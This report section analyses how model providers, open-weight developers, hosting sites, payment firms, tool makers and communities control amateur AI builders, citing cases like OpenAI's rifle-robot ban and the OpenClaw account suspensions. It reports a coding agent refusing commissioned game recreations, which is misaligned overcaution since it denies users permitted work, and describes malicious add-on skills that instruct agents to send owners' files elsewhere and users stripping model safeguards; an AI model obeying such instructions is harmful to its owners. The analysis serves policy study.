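Companies can refuse to serve an amateur even when no AI law covers the amateur's work. They need no court order, and their decisions often take effect at once. An amateur usually deals first with the company that makes the model, then with the site that hosts models and code, and then, if the project takes money, with a payment firm. The makers of shared tools and the members of online communities also influence what amateurs build, but they have less power to refuse anyone.

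### Model providers

A provider that rents out a model can set terms of use, make the model refuse some requests, monitor how customers use it and close accounts. For example, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) forbid people to use its services for developing or using weapons, or for intimate content made without consent. OpenAI may withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, and customers can appeal. These terms apply to hobbyists as well as businesses, whereas the EU's AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

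OpenAI enforced an earlier version of the policy against a hobbyist in January 2025. *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, by Tangermann, describes an engineer known online as STS 3D who linked ChatGPT to a motorised rifle mount and whose video of it spread on social media. OpenAI told Futurism that it had identified the violation itself and told the developer to stop before the site asked. The company cited its rules against weapons work and against automating certain systems that could endanger people.

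OpenAI acted quickly, but the video was already public, so the case is weak evidence that its monitoring would have found a builder who posted nothing. Closing the account also removed only one part of the build.

A model's refusal rule applies to every customer, including those with good reasons for asking. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports developers' complaints that Anthropic's coding agent also blocks work commissioned by clients, with no exemption. Recreating an old game is a common way for hobbyists to learn programming, so such a rule affects many people who don't intend to sell anything.

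Providers' most visible action against hobbyists in 2026 concerned the cost of running agents and had little to do with dangerous projects. Providers price subscriptions for people who type into a chat window, but an agent can work all day. Many OpenClaw users ran an agent for a flat monthly fee by logging in with a subscription.

In February 2026, Google cut off customers who used OpenClaw through Antigravity, its coding product, including some who paid $250 a month. Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, said the extra traffic had badly slowed the service for everyone else. VentureBeat reports that some users said they had lost their whole Google accounts, while Google said it had closed only their access to Antigravity. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Google sent no warning. On 27 February, Google restored everyone's access but kept the ban on outside tools, named OpenClaw in its rules and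 told people who wanted such tools to pay through an API key.

In *Explanation regarding the suspension of my account*, a post on Google's forum, a suspended customer wrote that they had not known the rule and that OpenClaw had not warned them. *Appeal for Account Suspension* claims that its poster never used OpenClaw. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but such mistakes are to be expected when software flags accounts by their traffic.

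Anthropic changed its position several times in 2026:

| Date | Anthropic's position on using OpenClaw and similar tools with a paid plan |
|---|---|
| Before April | Many people did so for the flat fee, although Anthropic had begun to block some outside tools |
| 4 April | Customers must pay separately for the use, by the amount of text |
| Mid-May | Anthropic announces a separate monthly credit for outside tools |
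| 15 June | Anthropic pauses that plan and says outside apps still draw on the subscription's limits |
| 7 October | Some plans gain monthly API credits, and Anthropic's own tools for running agents still draw on the subscription's limits |

The June and October positions come from Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). But in July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) described a coding tool that logged in to Claude directly and still charged by the token. How a tool connects may explain the difference. OpenClaw can pass requests to Anthropic's own Claude Code program, which draws on the subscription. A hobbyist would have had to follow these technical details closely to predict the next month's bill.

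Estimates of the cost to heavy users vary widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) says that one agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing at API prices. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* puts one demanding user's cost after the April change at $25 to $50 a day. That is $750 to $1,500 a month, or roughly four to seven times the price of a $200 plan. The Next Web also estimates that API prices were more than five times what heavy users had been paying, which is close to Forrester's figure, so the estimates in the thousands probably describe extreme cases. Even $750 a month would end many personal projects, since few families would pay that much for an assistant.

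Anthropic said it had limited capacity and was putting customers of its own products first. Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI weeks earlier, accused it of copying OpenClaw's features and then locking out open-source tools. Both explanations could be true. Either way, Anthropic sets the terms and also competes with what the amateurs are building, whereas a government agency would not compete with them.

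Competition also limits a provider's power. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that after Anthropic announced the tighter limits in May, customers said they would switch to OpenAI, which was offering new business customers two free months of its coding agent. Customers can avoid a safety rule in the same way if rival providers do not share it.

Providers also find it easier to detect heavy use than harmful use. A program that summarises one person's public posts every morning sends the same requests whether its owner is a fan or a stalker. Monitoring for volume would flag an enthusiast whose family assistant runs all night but miss a harasser who sends ten short requests a day.

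In DIY biology, the closest counterpart to a model provider is a supplier that screens DNA orders. Both see the customer's request before they fulfil it, and neither has to find the amateur first. The DNA supplier can judge requests more easily because it can compare a sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, while the danger in a request to a model often lies in a purpose that the text does not reveal. But the model provider keeps control for longer, since it can stop a build months after it first worked, whereas the DNA supplier loses control once it ships the order.

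### Open-weight developers

A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them, so it has to take precautions beforehand. It can filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, test the result and decide not to publish. It can also rent out access to the model first and watch how customers use it. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, which left it up to 12 days to decide against publishing them.

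Moonshot also filtered the model's training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed its models getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws with more training, although nobody had set out to teach them hacking. It traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in the later stage of training, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

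The company then compared versions trained with and without the removed material. In its test, an agent tries to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

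Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, which would otherwise have been 57 points. That fraction matters more to someone defending a network, because the filtered K3.1 Pro still does far better than K3 on Moonshot's test. The UK and US governments' testing institutes had already found K3 able to attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it a way in, TechInformed reports. In a long simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking.

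The modest effect suggests that much of the skill comes with general programming ability, which Moonshot's customers want. Heavier filtering would probably have produced a worse coding model.

Moonshot defended the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, so releasing it did not extend what attackers could already do, and that open models help defenders check old code. As a rule for releases, this preserves only a short buffer of the kind Toner describes. Maier points out that outsiders cannot check the comparison because Moonshot used its own test. Outsiders also could not measure what the filtering achieved, even with the weights, because Moonshot planned to release only the filtered version.

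Unlike account closure, filtering reaches everyone who uses the model, including people who work alone and tell no one. But it covers only that model, and Moonshot reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. Users can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and, according to Forkast, run copies where nobody can monitor them.

In DIY biology, a company makes a similar decision when it chooses which organism to put in a home kit. A harmless strain protects every buyer, including those who ignore the instructions. If the company makes a mistake, as the maker of the contaminated American kit did in 2017, it can stop selling the kit and warn its customers, and inspectors can look for the remaining kits. A model developer can stop offering its own download, but other people can keep making perfect copies of the model.

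### Hosting sites

Amateurs who run AI models usually download the weights from Hugging Face and the software to run them from GitHub, or go to Civitai for image-generation models. These sites can delete a file, hide it from searches, make people log in and accept conditions before downloading it, or close an uploader's account. All three publish rules on harmful content.

Hosting sites enforce their rules mostly after somebody complains. In July 2019, GitHub removed copies of a nudification program that its anonymous developer had just withdrawn from sale. It told Motherboard that it did not monitor users' uploads in advance but investigated reports of abuse. In 2024, GitHub explicitly banned projects that promote the use of synthetic media to make intimate images without consent. In January 2025, *WIRED* still found more than a dozen projects on the site linked to that use.

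Moderation is difficult partly because there are so many models. Schneider and Abraham, who counted about 230,000 models on Civitai, found it impossible to check listings by hand on the largest sites. At five minutes per model, checking all of Civitai's would take one moderator about 19,000 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work, and people would keep uploading new ones. Model weights are also harder to judge than a program because nobody can read them, so a moderator has to rely on the title and description or run the model.

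Hugging Face's best-known intervention against an individual came in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, had further trained an open model on posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist abuse, and had let bots based on it post there. He then published the model on Hugging Face, which first restricted access to it and then disabled downloads. This made the model harder for new users to get, but people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times, and the removal did not affect those copies.

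When one site tightens its rules, users can move banned models to another that has not, as happened with Civitai. For years Civitai allowed models of real people but forbade sexual images of them, a rule it could hardly enforce once a user had downloaded the model. In May 2025 it banned models of real people. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That was a small part of the nearly 35,000 that Oxford researchers had counted, so the ban probably put many of them out of reach of casual users, though the people most attached to this material kept some of it available.

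Lee, Li and Widder cite Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale's argument that model-hosting sites could become a fair place for regulators to act if they had help from outside analysts. The sites receive uploads from amateurs whom no official could find, and a shared list of removed files would let one site recognise what another had taken down. The list would catch exact copies, but a small change to a file would get it past a simple comparison.

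Hosting sites depend on other firms. The largest site for deepfake pornography closed in May 2025 after announcing that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn its service. The site had operated for about seven years, and neither it nor the provider has publicly explained why the service ended when it did.

Community biology labs are the closest parallel to hosting sites because they also provide shared facilities and can exclude people, but they have much more control. A lab's committee can ask what a project is for before it starts, and BioCurious requires modified organisms to stay on the premises. Hosting sites exist to let people download files, and they usually learn what a model is for only from the uploader.

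### Payment firms

Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard set rules for the merchants that take their cards. Payment processors, which handle the transactions, have to apply those rules and can drop merchants that break them, so few sites with paying customers can ignore the rules. Since 2021, for example, Mastercard has required adult sites to verify the age and identity of the people shown, which someone who makes a fake image of a stranger cannot do.

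Under this pressure, Civitai tightened its rules on extreme sexual content in April 2025, but its card processor stopped serving it in May because it would not remove explicit AI images altogether. Within days, Civitai banned likenesses of real people. It continued to host other explicit material and turned to alternative payment methods such as cryptocurrency.

Payment pressure was probably not the only cause, since President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in the same week and Civitai also cited changes in the law. The timing still suggests that payment firms mattered, because journalists and researchers had criticised the site's models of real people since 2023 without getting them banned.

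These controls can also affect hobbyists who have harmed nobody. In July 2025 itch.io, a site where many hobbyists publish their games, hid all its adult games from search after payment firms raised concerns about some of them. The games' developers had no chance to make their case, and many got no warning. About a week later the site began to restore the free games.

The order in which the games came back also shows that payment firms have no direct control over hobbyists who give their work away, and the Finnish survey found that few household innovators build to make money. Payment firms can reach such people only through the sites they use, as happened with Civitai. They have more effect at the third of the five dates in a capability's history, when somebody starts to sell it, because small sellers need to take cards. This is only a partial obstacle, since nudification services have continued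 to find customers and ways to charge them.

Financial firms' decisions can also reduce oversight. In DIY biology, "Ask a Biosafety Expert" closed because liability insurance cost too much. Insurers and card companies act on their own exposure to risk, so their decisions may either support or undermine public safety.

### Shared tools, add-ons and norms

The people who write a shared tool choose its default settings, which most users never change. The author of a popular tool can therefore affect more amateurs than any provider's enforcement team. In February 2026, after Google closed users' accounts, Steinberger announced that OpenClaw would drop its support for Google. This would keep ordinary users from breaking a rule that many had never heard of, whereas Google had punished people individually after they broke it. A warning on the login screen would have achieved much the same result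 without removing Google support.

Default settings can also expose users. *Google Bans OpenClaw Users*, a post on a security company's blog, reports that strangers could reach more than 21,000 OpenClaw installations over the internet. The company sells protection against such risks, so its figure deserves some caution, but presumably few owners wanted strangers to reach an agent with access to their files.

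Tool makers have mixed incentives to set safe defaults. A new user who has to approve every action may give up, and unpaid developers enjoy adding features more than restricting them. Users can also switch the protections off, or copy the code and remove them. Safe defaults therefore protect careless people and those around them, but do little against anyone who means harm.

Registries of add-ons, such as OpenClaw's ClawHub, can check what people upload before others install it. ClawHub began scanning its add-ons, called skills, after researchers found many malicious ones, but scanning works best on programs that resemble known malware. Many skills are largely instructions in ordinary language, and a sentence that tells an agent to send its owner's files elsewhere contains no malicious code. Spotting it takes a person or a model that understands what the instruction would do. German authorities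 did a similar check when they found dangerous bacteria in a commercial kit that buyers had no means of testing, but ClawHub relies on its own project and partners rather than public officials.

Community norms are the weakest of these controls. The documentation for Faceswap, a free program that grew out of the code first shared on Reddit in 2017, states that the project does not tolerate unethical uses such as swapping faces without consent. Its volunteers can refuse to give advice on such videos, but they cannot see what people do with the program at home. The statement has much the same strengths and limits as the DIY biology codes of 2011, which also set out expectations for people willing to follow them.

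Norms in AI communities may be even weaker. Community labs could enforce their codes of conduct by denying people access to the premises, and many members had learned caution at university. Members of r/LocalLLaMA don't need a shared workspace, and many joined partly to get away from other people's content rules. Their norms strongly favour sharing and repairing one another's work, which helps both useful and harmful tools.

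### How the controls compare

Almost none of these controls reach an amateur who has already downloaded a model and its tools, charges nothing, and neither posts about the work nor asks for help. Only measures the developer took before release still affect that person, and their effect may not last.

| Control | Who holds it | Which amateurs it reaches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms, refusals and account closure | Model providers | People who rent a closed model | Harmful requests can look ordinary, and customers can change provider |
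| Filtering of training data | Open-weight developers | Everyone who uses that model | It removes only part of the skill, and other models remain available |
| Removal of models and code | Hosting sites | People who upload files, and newcomers looking for them | Sites mostly wait for complaints, and users move copies elsewhere |
| Withdrawal of card payments | Card companies and processors | Sellers, and users of sites that need income | It misses free work and can hit lawful work |
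| Default settings | Makers of shared tools | Everyone who leaves the settings alone | Users can change them, and makers may prefer convenience |
| Checks on add-ons | Registries | People who install from the registry | Scanners can miss harmful instructions in plain language |
| Norms | Online communities | Members who want to stay in good standing | People who ignore them or work alone lose nothing |
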